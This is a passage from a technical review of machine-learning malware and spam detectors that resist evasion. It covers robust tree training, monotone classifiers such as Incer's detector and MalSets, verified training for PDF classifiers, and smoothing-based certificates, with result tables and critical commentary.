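| Census income | 45,222 people | Claim never to have married (cost 1); add up to $2,000 of capital gains (cost 50) |
| Wine quality | 6,497 wines | Raise the alcohol level by 0.5% if it is below 11% (cost 20) |
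| Credit card default | 30,000 customers | Reduce a late payment by one month (cost 10) |

The researchers compared Treant with adversarial boosting and the four-case method, training each one with the attacker's actual budget. They searched all the relevant attacks, so a weak attack could not have inflated the results. The table gives the ROC AUC under attack for the smallest and largest budgets.

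| Data and budget | Adversarial boosting | Four-case method | Treant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, 30 | 0.902 | 0.883 | 0.897 |
| Census, 120 | 0.793 | 0.528 | 0.887 |
| Wine, 20 | 0.824 | 0.795 | 0.821 |
| Wine, 120 | 0.732 | 0.544 | 0.801 |
| Credit, 10 | 0.749 | 0.748 | 0.765 |
| Credit, 60 | 0.622 | 0.613 | 0.744 |

Treant performed about as well as adversarial boosting against a weak attacker, but its ROC AUC was 9% to 20% higher against the strongest. The four-case method performed close to guessing against the strongest attacker on two of the datasets. Training Treant for the largest attack budget reduced its performance only a little when there was no attack, and training it for a much smaller budget than the attacker's still gave nearly the best protection.

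Some of Treant's advantage may come from using a random forest, because the two methods it was compared with both use boosting. In the same study, ordinary random forests generally withstood the attacks better than ordinary boosted trees. A random forest grown with the four-case method would have been a fairer comparison.

The type of attacker may also explain why the four-case method did so badly here but came within two points of Treant in the GROOT tests. Vos and Verwer's attacker could change every feature equally in both directions, which is what the four-case method assumes. The rules for the census, wine and credit data mostly let the attacker change a feature in only one direction, and they apply to only a few features.

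Treant's main drawback is that it trains slowly. It runs a solver for every possible split, and its training time grows roughly with the square of the number of files, so doubling the files makes training take about four times as long. Ordinary trees and GROOT take only slightly more than twice as long when the number of files doubles.

### Protecting the ensemble as a whole

Treant makes each tree robust individually, but an attacker has to change the combined output of all the trees. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) chooses each new tree according to how easy it is to evade the ensemble so far.

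They can do this exactly for decision stumps, trees with only one split. The earlier three-tree detector is made of stumps, two that test x₁ (at 0.4 and 0.6) and one that tests x₂ (at 0.5). Suppose the attacker can lower each feature of the input (0.7, 0.6) by up to 0.15. Lowering x₁ to 0.55 reduces the total of the first two stumps from +2 to 0, and lowering x₂ to 0.45 changes the third from +1 to −1. The lowest possible score is 0 − 1 = −1, so the input can evade detection.

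Each stump tests a single feature, and an L∞ limit lets the attacker change each feature independently, so the algorithm can find the stumps' lowest total for each feature separately and add up the results. Even with thousands of stumps, this requires little work beyond sorting their thresholds.

Deeper trees test several features, so the calculation can no longer be split by feature. Andriushchenko and Hein instead use the rough bound described earlier, which adds up the worst reachable leaf in each tree. This bound can be too pessimistic, but it accounts for every possible evasion within the limit. They then fit the new tree to minimise the loss calculated from this bound, giving more weight to files that the existing trees leave easy to disguise.

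The method improves test results and also guarantees a limit on the error an attacker can cause. For boosted trees on handwritten digits, at most 12.5% of the test images could be misclassified when the attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.3. On small colour photographs, the limit was 74.7%, even though each pixel could change by only 8/255. Andriushchenko and Hein describe these results as competitive with those of neural networks trained for provable robustness. The method assumes that every feature can change by the same amount in both directions, so it would need to be modified to use a cost-driven constraint.

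### The greedy method on benchmark data

Chen, Wang and colleagues first tested their greedy search without cost ratings, giving every feature the same L∞ limit. Boosted trees trained this way had an average exact evasion distance 2.78 times that of trees trained ordinarily and 1.25 times that of trees trained with the four-case method.

| Data | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, four-case | Accuracy, greedy | Distance, greedy against ordinary | Distance, greedy against four-case |
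|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 97.8% | 96.4% | 99.3% | 2.01 times | 1.34 times |
| RNA | 96.5% | 88.1% | 89.6% | 1.94 times | 1.19 times |
| Engine misfires | 97.9% | 96.0% | 93.7% | 1.72 times | 1.42 times |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 98.6% | 5.45 times | 1.06 times |

Without the digits, the average would be 1.89 instead of 2.78. On the RNA data, the false positive rate also rose from 2.6% to 7.4%, while the four-case method's was 4.4%.

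For random forests, the average distance was 3.52 times the distance under ordinary training. Chen, Wang and colleagues also report a 1.7-fold improvement over the four-case method, but the ratios for the four datasets average about 1.5.

The largest improvement over the four-case method in these forests was on the misfire data, where the average evasion distance was 2.07 times as large. But this forest almost never predicted misfires. Its accuracy was 92.3%, compared with 90.5% for always predicting "normal", and its ROC AUC was only 0.749. A model that labels nearly everything "normal" can have a large average distance because an attacker must change a normal reading a lot to get it labeled a misfire. Evasion distance is therefore misleading unless the detector still catches most of what it should.

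### Cost-aware detectors for spam links

The main test used the 25 features of spam links on Twitter. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained 19 cost-aware models (M1 to M19) with different boxes and, for comparison, three models with the four-case method, using L∞ limits of 0.03 (C1), 0.05 (C2) and 0.1 (C3). The table shows the most informative of these. Attack costs use the weights 1, 2, 4 and infinity. The last column gives the share of spam tweets each model catches when its threshold is set for a 1% false positive rate.

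| Model | Accuracy | False positive rate | Attack cost | Spam caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.38% | 0.89% | 0.010 | 99.7% |
| C1 | 96.59% | 5.49% | 0.080 | 81.8% |
| C2 | 94.51% | 7.27% | 0.133 | 79.1% |
| C3 | 91.89% | 11.96% | 0.156 | 69.3% |
| M1 | 98.24% | 2.05% | 0.099 | 96.1% |
| M2 | 96.54% | 4.09% | 0.106 | 79.5% |
| M6 | 97.82% | 2.65% | 0.104 | 91.6% |

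M2 raised the attack cost by a factor of 10.6, from 0.010 to 0.106, but it wrongly flagged about 2,900 benign test tweets, 4.6 times as many as the ordinary model. If both models were set to a false positive rate of 1%, M2 would miss about 11,400 spam tweets, or one in five, while the ordinary model would miss about 150.

M1 looks like a better choice than M2. Its attack cost was 9.9 times that of the ordinary model, nearly as high as M2's, and M1 had half as many false positives as M2. At a false positive rate of 1%, M1 would miss about 2,200 spam tweets, far fewer than M2 but many more than the ordinary model.

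The attack costs in the table don't apply at the adjusted thresholds. To reduce the false positive rate to 1%, the operator of a robust model has to raise the score threshold for an alarm. A spammer can then evade detection with a smaller reduction in score, which lowers the attack cost. The researchers didn't measure attack costs at equal false positive rates, which would be the most useful comparison for an operator.

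Chen, Wang and colleagues claim that cost-aware training gives higher accuracy, fewer false positives and a higher attack cost than training with an L∞ limit. The comparison between M6 and C1 supports this. M6 was more accurate, had less than half the false positive rate and had a higher attack cost under all four sets of weights (0.104, 0.090, 0.070 and 0.068, compared with 0.080, 0.070, 0.062 and 0.054 for C1).

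The claim doesn't hold for C2 and C3, which had the highest attack costs under every set of weights. None of the 19 cost-aware models reached C2's cost of 0.133 under the first set. Cost-aware training was therefore better at moderate false positive rates, while the four-case method achieved the highest attack costs by allowing many more false positives.

This pattern makes sense because an L∞ limit also guards against changes that a spammer can't easily make, which reduces the detector's accuracy for protection it may not need. A cost-driven constraint can let the trees keep using features that are hard to manipulate, with almost no restriction.

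The ordinary model was also smaller than the robust ones. It had 30 trees with up to eight levels, while all the robust models had 150 trees with up to 24 levels, so some of the tenfold increase in attack cost could come from the larger ensemble rather than from robust splitting. An ordinary model of the same size would have settled this, but Chen, Wang and colleagues don't report one. The comparison between M6 and C1 is fairer because both have the same size limits.

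### Choosing the size of the box

For the spam links, a larger box often did not produce a detector that was harder to evade, even though it represents a stronger attacker. M1 to M5 used the same proportions between the cost categories but increasingly large boxes.

| Model | Largest change allowed at negligible cost | Accuracy | False positive rate | Attack cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.08 | 98.24% | 2.05% | 0.099 |
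| M2 | 0.12 | 96.54% | 4.09% | 0.106 |
| M3 | 0.20 | 96.96% | 4.10% | 0.064 |
| M4 | 0.28 | 94.38% | 4.25% | 0.043 |
| M5 | 0.32 | 93.85% | 9.62% | 0.034 |

M5 had the largest box but the lowest attack cost of the five, and its false positive rate was nearly five times M1's. In a second group with different proportions, the attack cost fell steadily as the box grew. In a third it went up and down, and in a fourth it rose. For the models trained with the four-case method, the attack cost rose each time their limit increased.

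One possible explanation is that a very large box makes most files uncertain at most thresholds. The worst-case gain is then close to zero for almost every split, so the algorithm has little basis for choosing between them. Chance may also contribute, since each row describes a single trained model. In the third group, for example, increasing the change allowed at negligible cost from 0.04 to 0.06 halved the attack cost, but increasing it to 0.10 brought the attack cost almost back to its earlier level.

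Chen, Wang and colleagues recommend trying several boxes and choosing the model with the best balance of accuracy and robustness. A box that matches the changes spammers can realistically make may therefore not produce the strongest detector. Each candidate needs its own exact search for the evasions that take the least effort, preferably on files that the defender doesn't use for the final result.

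## Detectors whose score never falls when content is added

A monotone detector's score can't fall when certain chosen features rise, so an attacker who can only add pages, words or imports can't make a malicious file look more benign. This protection holds for changes of any size, provided they all go in one direction, whereas robust splitting protects a detector only against changes up to a chosen size.

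Formally, a detector f is monotone in a set of features J if

$$f(x) \le f(\tilde{x}) \quad \text{whenever } x_j \le \tilde{x}_j \text{ for } j \in J \text{ and } x_j = \tilde{x}_j \text{ for } j \notin J$$

A detector can also be constrained so that its score never rises when a feature increases. Chen, Liao and colleagues suggest this constraint for a Twitter account's spam score and its number of followers, because accounts with more followers cost more.

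### Why additions fail and removals don't

Suppose a detector flags every file that scores at least t, and a malicious file has f(x) ≥ t. If the attacker's additions only raise features in J, then f(x̃) ≥ f(x) ≥ t, and the detector still flags the file. This holds however much the attacker adds, however well the attacker knows the detector, and whatever side effects the additions have, as long as those also only raise features in J. Adding good words to spam, padding PDFs and transplanting code into Android apps therefore all fail against such a detector.

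The features must also be monotone, meaning that adding content never lowers them. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, point out that histograms usually break this condition. If 20 of a program's 100 bytes are zeros, their share is 20%, and appending 100 nonzero bytes halves that share but doesn't lower the number of zeros.

Gimenez and colleagues show that a monotone classifier on monotone features is robust. They also prove that, conversely, every robust detector is equivalent to a monotone classifier on suitably transformed features. This doesn't make an accurate robust detector easy to find, because the right transformation may be hard to learn.

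Monotonicity gives no protection when the attacker removes or rewrites something the detector relies on. If a covert miner renames a hash function, the feature for that function's name drops from 1 to 0, and the score may fall. A monotone detector that flagged Xu and colleagues' original PDFs would also have flagged the 761 evasive versions that had only gained features, but it might have missed the other 2,098, which had lost some.

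### What the rule costs on ten files

The ordinary tree for the ten invented PDFs treats length as evidence that a file is benign, so adding pages evades it. A detector that is monotone in both page count and JavaScript markers can't treat length this way. The best such detector flags every file with at least one marker. It catches M1 to M4, but misses M5 and wrongly flags B4, a benign 12-page document with one marker.

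Any monotone detector using these two features makes at least two errors. B4 has more pages than M2 and as many markers, so a detector that flags M2 must also flag B4. Similarly, one that flags M5 must also flag the longer benign files without JavaScript. The benefit is that adding pages to M1 doesn't help it evade detection. The attacker would have to remove its JavaScript, which the exploit probably needs.

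### Enforcing the order in boosted trees

As they grow each tree, XGBoost and LightGBM reject any split that would give a lower output to higher values of a constrained feature. In the ten-file example, the page-count split gave short files +0.8 and long files −1.0, so they would now reject it. The JavaScript split gives −0.67 to files without markers and +0.67 to files with them, which satisfies the constraint.

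Later splits can still undo this order. Suppose M5 and B4 are the only encrypted files, and the tree next splits both branches on encryption. M5 then gets a leaf with output +0.4, and B4 gets one with output −0.4. Adding a JavaScript marker to M5 would move it to B4's leaf and lower its score.

The training algorithm therefore passes bounds down the tree. *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (Auguste, Smirnov and Malory, 2020) describes how LightGBM did this at the time. LightGBM took the midpoint between the two outputs, here 0, as the maximum for every later leaf on the lower side and the minimum for every later leaf on the upper side. M5 and B4 would both get 0, so the extra marker would not lower M5's score. An ensemble that adds up or averages its trees follows the rule if every tree does.

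LightGBM's midpoint cap is stricter than necessary. In an example from Auguste and colleagues, a split produces outputs of 0.3 and 0.6, so LightGBM caps the lower branch at 0.45, although some points in it have a true value of 0.7. The upper branch later splits into leaves of 0.5 and 0.8. The lower-branch points with a true value of 0.7 only have to stay below the 0.8 leaf, so a method that compares each leaf with its actual neighbours can assign them 0.7.

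On census data with three constrained features, their best method reduced the loss by up to 1% early in training but by only about 0.1% at the best point. They didn't test a malware detector with thousands of constrained features, where the gain might be larger. According to XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints*, the library's faster training settings can also produce needlessly shallow trees, because they leave fewer thresholds to choose from and the constraint may rule out all of them.

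### Linear models and neural networks

A linear model is monotone if none of its weights is negative. In the earlier spam example, requiring every weight to be at least 0 would stop "agenda" and "attached" from lowering the message's score, so the filter would still block it.

A neural network is monotone if all its weights are non-negative and each unit's output never falls as its input rises. Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, notes that on yes-or-no features such a network learns a monotone Boolean function, so it can express "A and B" or "A or B" but not "A and not B". He then tried softer restrictions to recover accuracy, but these don't fully guarantee that the score never falls when content is added.

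*Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) proposed restricting weights to non-negative values to defend malware detectors, including MalConv. Other researchers later evaded the restricted MalConv by appending content. *Mal2GCN* (2021) traces the failure to the network's embedding layer, which replaces each byte with learned numbers. Even non-negative weights in that layer don't make the whole network monotone.

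### Incer's detector for Windows malware

In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018), Incer, Theodorides and colleagues built a monotone XGBoost detector for Windows programs. They started with about 200,000 yes-or-no features from an earlier study and considered whether an attacker could easily switch each kind on, off or both. They kept the features that were hard to change in at least one direction, leaving about 100,000.

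| Features | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Imported functions | Kept | Easy to add, harder to remove |
| File, registry and process operations | Kept | Easy to add, but the malware may need the existing ones |
| Packers, which hide a program's contents | Merged into one feature | Attackers can switch packers but have a reason to use one |
| Trusted digital signatures | Kept, with values reversed | Easy to remove, very hard to obtain |
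| Header data and network addresses | Dropped | Easy to change in either direction |
| Sequences of Windows function calls | Dropped | Inserting a call breaks up existing sequences |

Incer and colleagues had to redefine some features. The earlier study recorded separately whether a program imported a library in its file or loaded it while running. An attacker can swap one for the other, so they merged the two. They also replaced counts of file operations with thresholds, such as "opened at least 32 files".

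The signature features show that a monotone detector can use some benign evidence. Each is 1 if a particular trusted company has not signed the program and 0 if it has. Removing a signature raises the score, and an attacker could lower it only by adding a trusted company's signature, which the attacker can't get. Incer and colleagues included only well-known signers that had signed at least 100 benign programs and no malware in the training data.

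### The cost of security

The data came from 1.1 million programs that VirusTotal scanned between 2011 and 2014. For each of five dates, Incer and colleagues trained on 500,000 earlier scans and tested on the next 40,000. On average, the monotone detector caught 61.9% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1.0%, compared with 74.6% at 0.9% for an ordinary XGBoost detector with all the features.

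Incer and colleagues call this loss of about 13 percentage points the "cost of security". They argue that the ordinary detector's higher rate holds only while nobody tries to evade it. Zhong and colleagues had evaded an earlier detector by changing an average of five features. No combination of the changes that Incer and colleagues considered easy to make can make the monotone detector miss a program it already catches.

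The 13-point loss combines any effects of the monotone rule and of using about half as many features. An ordinary detector trained on the reduced feature set would have shown how much of the loss comes from the monotone rule. The loss ranged from 8 points in July 2013 to 20 in June 2014.

Incer and colleagues then combined the two detectors, which avoided most of the loss when there is no attack. They flagged a program if either detector did, with stricter thresholds to keep the total false positive rate near 1%. Over the five dates, the combination caught an average of 75.2% of the malware, about as much as the ordinary detector alone. Its monotone part caught 56.0%, about six points less than the monotone detector alone, and adding content can't disguise those programs.

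Monotonicity didn't keep the detector accurate over time. When trained on scans from before 22 March 2013 and tested on scans from June 2014, it caught only 44.3% of the malware, with a false positive rate of 4.6%. The ordinary detector did only slightly better, catching 46.6% with a false positive rate of 3.8%.

### Taking the maximum instead of the sum

MalSets, the detector that Herzog and colleagues propose in *More Is Never Less*, is designed to lose less accuracy. It treats an Android app as a set of text strings, such as permissions and function names. A text encoder turns each string into a list of numbers, and a small neural network reduces that list to 200 values, called channels. For each channel, MalSets keeps the largest value found in any of the app's strings, then adds up the 200 results with non-negative weights:

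$$f(S) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{200} w_j \max_{s \in S} \phi_j(s), \qquad w_j \ge 0$$

Here S is the set of strings, φ_j(s) is the value of string s in channel j, and b is a constant.

To see why the maximum helps, suppose one malicious string has a value of 3 in some channel and each harmless string has −1. Adding four harmless strings lowers the sum to −1, but the maximum stays at 3.

Even with the maximum, the score can fall if the last layer has a negative weight. Suppose a second channel responds to benign content and has a weight of −2. Adding a string that raises that channel's maximum by 2 lowers the score by 4. MalSets prevents this by allowing no negative weights in the last layer. The encoder and the small network need no restriction, because adding a string doesn't change the values of the strings already there.

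Summing can also be safe if no string has a negative value. Herzog and colleagues tested such a version with the same monotone last layer, and no attack evaded it. Its F1 score was 36.3%, compared with 38.4% for MalSets, so in this test taking the maximum improved accuracy but not security.

### Five attackers and 224,965 apps

Herzog and colleagues used 224,965 Google Play apps dated 2021 to 2024, about a tenth of them malware. They trained each detector on apps from 2021, adjusted it on apps from the next six months and tested it on apps from the remaining 30 months. Every month, they also gave each detector the correct labels for 400 new apps, mostly ones it had classified with low confidence.

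All five attackers could add up to 100 pieces of benign code to each malicious app:

- The blind random attacker drew pieces without knowing which features the detector used.
- The informed random attacker drew only pieces that added a feature the detector measured.
- EvadeDroid tried random pieces and kept those that lowered the score.
- AdvDroidZero used the detector's responses to guide its search, and could also add permissions.
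- The white-box attacker always chose the piece that lowered the score most.

The table gives F1 scores and the share of detected malware that each attacker disguised. In the last row, the white-box attacker modified all the malware from January 2022 onwards, and the modified apps replaced the originals in the monthly retraining.

| | Random forest | LightGBM | Monotone boosted trees | MalSets without monotone layer | MalSets |
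|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, no attack | 38.3% | 38.1% | 23.9% | 48.1% | 38.4% |
| Evaded, blind random | 78.7% | 67.6% | 0% | 46.9% | 0% |
| Evaded, informed random | 92.6% | 96.0% | 0% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Evaded, EvadeDroid | 91.8% | 100% | 0% | 71.0% | 0% |
| Evaded, AdvDroidZero | 79.8% | 90.0% | 0% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Evaded, white-box | 100% | 100% | 0% | 96.5% | 0% |
| F1, attacked and retrained | 7.5% | 9.1% | 23.9% | 36.7% | 38.4% |

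MalSets matched the random forest and LightGBM without an attack and did far better under attack. Its advantage over monotone boosted trees is also large, but the boosted trees used only 10,000 selected strings, while MalSets used every string. When Herzog and colleagues limited MalSets to the same 10,000, its F1 score was 35.0%. The boosted trees reached 28.2% with 100,000 strings. More strings therefore help, but most of the gap remains. The boosted trees were also adapted from Incer's method without its careful feature selection.

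The monotone layer that gives MalSets its guarantee also lowers its F1 score by almost 10 points, because it prevents the detector from treating benign content as evidence that an app is harmless. Two of the 12 existing detectors in the comparison also scored higher than MalSets when there was no attack, the better one with 43.6%. All these scores are low. If precision and recall were equal, an F1 score of 38.4% would mean that a detector missed more than 60% of the malware and that more than 60% of its alarms were false.

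The last row weakens the case for a strict guarantee. After monthly retraining on attacked apps, the version without the monotone layer scored 36.7%, only slightly below MalSets. But when the attacker kept adding code until an app looked benign enough to avoid being selected for labelling by the analyst, that version fell to 30.3%, while MalSets stayed at 38.4%.

### Limits of the Android test

Herzog and colleagues updated each app's features using a record of which features each piece of code adds, without building the modified apps. Some apps with up to 100 added pieces might not have worked, so real attackers may do worse against the ordinary detectors than the table suggests. The zeros for the monotone detectors follow from the detectors' design, so they don't depend on whether the modified apps would have worked. For the same reason, the experiment is not independent evidence that such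 detectors withstand real attackers, who can do more than add code.

The guarantee assumes that every string found in the original app is still found in the modified one. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can remove or obfuscate features, but exclude this from the test. For example, an attacker who encrypts a suspicious web address may hide it from MalSets without changing what the app does, and MalSets might then miss the app.

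Monotone detectors are also still vulnerable to poisoning. An attacker could add strings typical of malware to harmless apps and get those apps into the training data labeled "benign". Training would then give those strings less weight, which could let real malware through.

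## Proving that a detector is robust

A detector can withstand every attack that researchers try and still be easy to evade, because a better attack may exist. The structure of a monotone detector rules out evasion by adding content, but researchers have to prove that a trained detector withstands other kinds of change.

### Surviving attacks and ruling them out

*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* uses two measures of robustness. Estimated robust accuracy is the share of malicious test files that a detector still catches after a particular attack. Verified robust accuracy is the share that the detector is proven to catch after any change within set limits.

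The share of files a detector catches under attack can be much higher than the share it can be proven to catch. In one test, an adversarially trained neural network caught 84.6% of malicious PDFs when a gradient attack could insert content into one part of each file. But the verifier could not prove for even one file that the network would catch every such insertion. The true share lies between 0% and 84.6%, because the attack can miss evasions and the verifier can fail to prove robustness that exists. When the attack could insert content anywhere in the file, the network caught 94.7%. The attack must have missed some evasions there, since every insertion allowed in the first setting was still allowed.

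Verified accuracy is a local guarantee because each proof covers changes to only one tested file. If 99% of the test files have a proof, the detector is probably also robust to changes in most new malicious files, provided they resemble the test files. But malware changes over time, and an attacker can start from an unusual file. A global guarantee covers these cases too, because it holds for every possible input.

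### Counting the changed parts of a PDF

A proof of robustness needs a precise limit on what the attacker can change. The usual distance measures are poorly suited to setting this limit for Hidost, whose features record which paths are present in a PDF's tree. An attacker can easily change the metadata or add pages, but changing the metadata alters at most four features, while adding pages can alter up to 1,195.

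The paper therefore introduces the subtree distance. Each branch directly below a PDF's root, with everything under it, is one subtree, and the distance between two PDFs is the number of subtrees that differ. An attacker who adds any number of pages changes only one subtree, so the distance is one. The PDFs in the study had 42 possible subtrees.

Two kinds of robustness property use this distance. An insertion property requires the detector to keep flagging a malicious PDF after any insertion into a given number of subtrees. A deletion property requires the same after any deletion from a given number of subtrees. For a PDF whose subtrees are its type, its pages and its opening action, the deletion property at distance one covers removing all or part of any one of them. If the opening action contains the exploit, removing that action makes the file harmless, but the property still requires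 the detector to flag the file. The researchers accepted such cases as long as the detector did not flag many more benign files.

They chose Hidost's features because an insertion into one subtree can only switch that subtree's missing paths from 0 to 1, whereas PDFrate's page count can rise almost without limit. They used a neural network because it had better methods for training with proofs. They noted that adversarially training a random forest requires manually adjusting the trees' complexity to keep accuracy acceptable.

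### Bounding the worst case

Insertions into the page subtree alone allow 2^1,195 combinations of features, far too many to test. The verifier instead calculates a range that is certain to contain every score the permitted changes could produce. If every score in that range counts as malicious, no permitted change can make the detector classify the file as benign.

Suppose a small network flags an input when its score is above 0. It has two internal units with values 2x and 3x, and its score is 2 + 2x − 3x, where the attacker can set x anywhere from 0 to 1. A verifier that treats the units separately gives them ranges of 0 to 2 and 0 to 3, so it calculates a minimum score of 2 + 0 − 3 = −1. The score can't actually fall that low, because both units depend on the same x. Symbolic interval analysis, the method used in the PDF study, keeps track of that dependence. It simplifies the score to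 2 − x, which is never below 1, and so proves that no allowed value of x evades detection. Real networks also contain non-linear steps, which the method bounds between straight lines, so the range it calculates can still be wider than the true one.

The same bound can guide training. For each malicious file, the training loss becomes

$$L(y, f(x)) + \max_{\tilde{x} \in D_k(x)} L(y, f(\tilde{x}))$$

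The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second is the worst loss over all permitted changes. Adversarial training only estimates the second term. Verifiable training replaces it with an upper bound, so reducing the bound also limits the loss from permitted changes that nobody has tried.

The researchers trained on about 13,000 PDFs from the same archive that Xu and colleagues used, and tried to prove robustness for 3,416 malicious test files. The last four columns of the table give verified accuracy.

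| Detector | False positive rate | Delete from 1 subtree | Insert into 1 | Delete from 2 | Insert anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.07% | 90.25% | 0% | 49.82% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained network | 0.15% | 98.51% | 0% | 87.47% | 0% |
| Monotone boosted trees (100) | 1.78% | 7.67% | 99.04% | 0% | 99.04% |
| Verified network, two properties | 0.56% | 99.68% | 91.86% | 85.28% | 0% |
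| Verified network, three properties | 1.89% | 99.03% | 99.00% | 58.58% | 88.99% |

The paper's main result came from the network trained on two properties, deletion and insertion at distance one. Its verified accuracy averaged 92.27% over those two properties and a third that it was not trained on, deletion from two subtrees. Its ordinary accuracy was 99.74%, compared with 99.95% for the ordinary network.

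The false positive rate rose from 0.07% to 0.56%, or from two to about 15 of the 2,698 benign test files. Protection against insertions anywhere raised the rate to 1.89%, similar to that of the monotone trees.

### Attackers outside the limits

Real attackers can change more than one or two subtrees, so the researchers improved Xu and colleagues' genetic attack and ran it on 495 malicious PDFs with no limit on the changes.

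Two edits, such as inserting or deleting an object, were enough to disguise every file from the ordinary network. The network trained on two properties took up to 43 edits, hence the paper's claim that attackers needed up to 21 times as many. However, 15 edits were enough to disguise 63% of the files from this network, and the attack eventually disguised all of them. The adversarially trained network, which already had some protection, took up to six edits, so the gain over it was about sevenfold.

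The genetic attack was ineffective against the monotone trees and the network trained on three properties, partly because it sometimes deleted the exploit. The researchers then let the attack move the exploit to another place in the file where a PDF reader would still run it. A single move allowed about 70% of the files to evade the monotone trees. The network trained on three properties still caught 44% after a three-week attack that combined such moves with edits spread over many subtrees.

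None of the properties covered reverse mimicry, which starts from a benign PDF. The network trained on two properties missed all 250 reverse-mimicry files. The network trained on three properties caught 127 (50.8%), and the monotone trees caught 122 (48.8%).

### Tree ensembles that are quick to check

Calculating a range for the score works for trees as well as neural networks, but checking a tree ensemble exactly can take a very long time. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) proposes training only ensembles that are easy to check.

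One example is a majority vote of three trees that test the same feature at thresholds of 10, 12 and 17. An input has the value 11 for that feature, and the attacker can change it by up to 2. Lowering the value to 10 or less flips one tree, and raising it above 12 flips another. Two of the three trees are vulnerable, but the attacker can't flip both at once, so the ensemble is robust. A verifier that checked each tree separately and counted the vulnerable ones would wrongly classify the ensemble as vulnerable.

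This conflict can arise only when different trees have nearby thresholds on the same feature. If the attacker can change a feature by at most k, and thresholds on that feature in different trees are more than 2k apart, the attacker can use the feature to flip at most one tree. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues call an ensemble with this property large-spread. Attacks on different trees in such an ensemble use different features, so they can be combined as long as their total size stays within the attacker's limit.

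The verifier can then find the smallest change that flips each tree, sort these changes by size, and combine just enough of the smallest to change the majority vote. Suppose an ensemble has five trees and the attacker can flip only three of them, with changes of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05. Evasion requires all three changes, which together have an L∞ distance of 0.05 and an L1 distance of 0.10. An attacker with a limit of 0.08 could therefore evade the ensemble under L∞ but not under L1. For m trees with N nodes in total, the check takes time proportional to N + m log m, so it remains fast for large ensembles.

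Training such an ensemble is harder. Ordinary random forests reuse the same important features and thresholds, and in the researchers' data, any two trees from such a forest broke the rule. Their algorithm starts with a forest several times larger than needed and picks one tree at random. It then adds the tree whose features conflict least with those already chosen, moves conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts, and discards the tree if conflicts remain. It also helps to divide the features into groups, so that an ensemble of 100 trees can, for example, consist of four sets of 25, each using different features.

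On four public datasets, including one of web spam, the checks took seconds on ordinary hardware. The large-spread ensembles were more robust than ordinary ones but less accurate when there was no attack. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) extends the method from majority-vote ensembles to boosted ones, such as those built with LightGBM.

The method probably suits some security data better than others. If a feature runs from 0 to 1 and the attacker can change it by 0.1, thresholds in different trees must be more than 0.2 apart, so at most five trees can use that feature. If the attacker can switch a yes-or-no feature freely, only one tree can use it. Hidost's features are all of this kind, so the trees in a large-spread ensemble could not share the most informative paths.

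### Certificates based on votes

Several malware defences from 2023 onwards use smoothing, which classifies many altered or partial copies of an input and combines the results by vote. If the vote is lopsided enough, a small change to the input can't reverse it.

DRSM, a 2023 defence, applies this idea to MalConv by classifying separate windows of a program's bytes and taking a majority vote. If 16 of 20 windows vote "malicious", an attacker who overwrites a block of bytes touching three windows can reduce the vote to 13 against 7 at worst, so the file is still flagged. This gives a certificate for changes to one continuous block of limited length, but small changes scattered across the program could affect every window. Another 2023 defence, by Gibert and colleagues, gives certificates against overwritten or appended content.

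*RS-Del* (2023) classifies copies of a file with random parts deleted. Its certificates use edit distance, which counts insertions and deletions as well as substitutions, so an attacker can't escape the guarantee by shifting later bytes. But *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) argues that these certificates are meaningful only for small edits. Attackers can easily append many kilobytes of benign content. CertRob (2024) applies smoothing to PDF features and limits which of them can change.

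Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, use smoothing with LightGBM, which makes their work more relevant to tree ensembles. They divide the 2,381 EMBER features of a Windows program into groups of about 50. For each of 50 copies, they set a fifth of the groups to zero and add random noise to a tenth of the remaining features. The detector then takes a majority vote. From the votes, they calculate a certified radius,

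$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{lower}})$$

Here σ is the size of the noise, p_lower is a cautious estimate of the winning side's share of the vote, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. In the example, the detector classifies 90 of 100 copies as malicious, so p_lower is about 0.78. With σ at 0.3, the radius is 0.23 in L2 distance.

The certified radius doesn't prove that the detector is robust. Its formula comes from a theorem about detectors that add normally distributed noise to every feature, but this detector adds it to only about 8% of the features in each copy, so the theorem doesn't apply.

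The attack results are also weaker evidence than they appear. Giri and colleagues used a program that rewrites malware without changing what it does. The ordinary detector still caught 99.80% of the rewritten files and the smoothed one caught 99.86%, so there was almost no evasion to prevent. The gap widened only when the researchers also corrupted features at random. With 40% of feature groups corrupted, the ordinary detector caught 84.14% and the smoothed one 99.60%. But the smoothed detector had trained on similar corruption, and an attacker wouldn't choose changes at random.

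### Rules for every possible input

Chen, Liao and colleagues sought global guarantees on the three datasets of spam accounts, spam links and mining pages. Besides monotonicity, they defined rules for features that attackers can change at little cost. In the formulas, F(x) is the detector's score, which is 0 or more for a flagged input, and g turns the score into a probability.

Stability limits how much one feature can matter. If x and x′ differ only in that feature, then

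$$|F(x) - F(x')| \le c$$

For spam accounts, the researchers set c to 8 for each of the eight low-cost features, such as the share of tweets with links. Changing that share can therefore lower an account's score by at most 8, whatever the new value.

High confidence protects inputs that the detector is almost sure about. If x and x′ differ only in low-cost features that the attacker is allowed to change, then

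$$g(F(x)) \ge \delta \;\Rightarrow\; F(x') \ge 0$$

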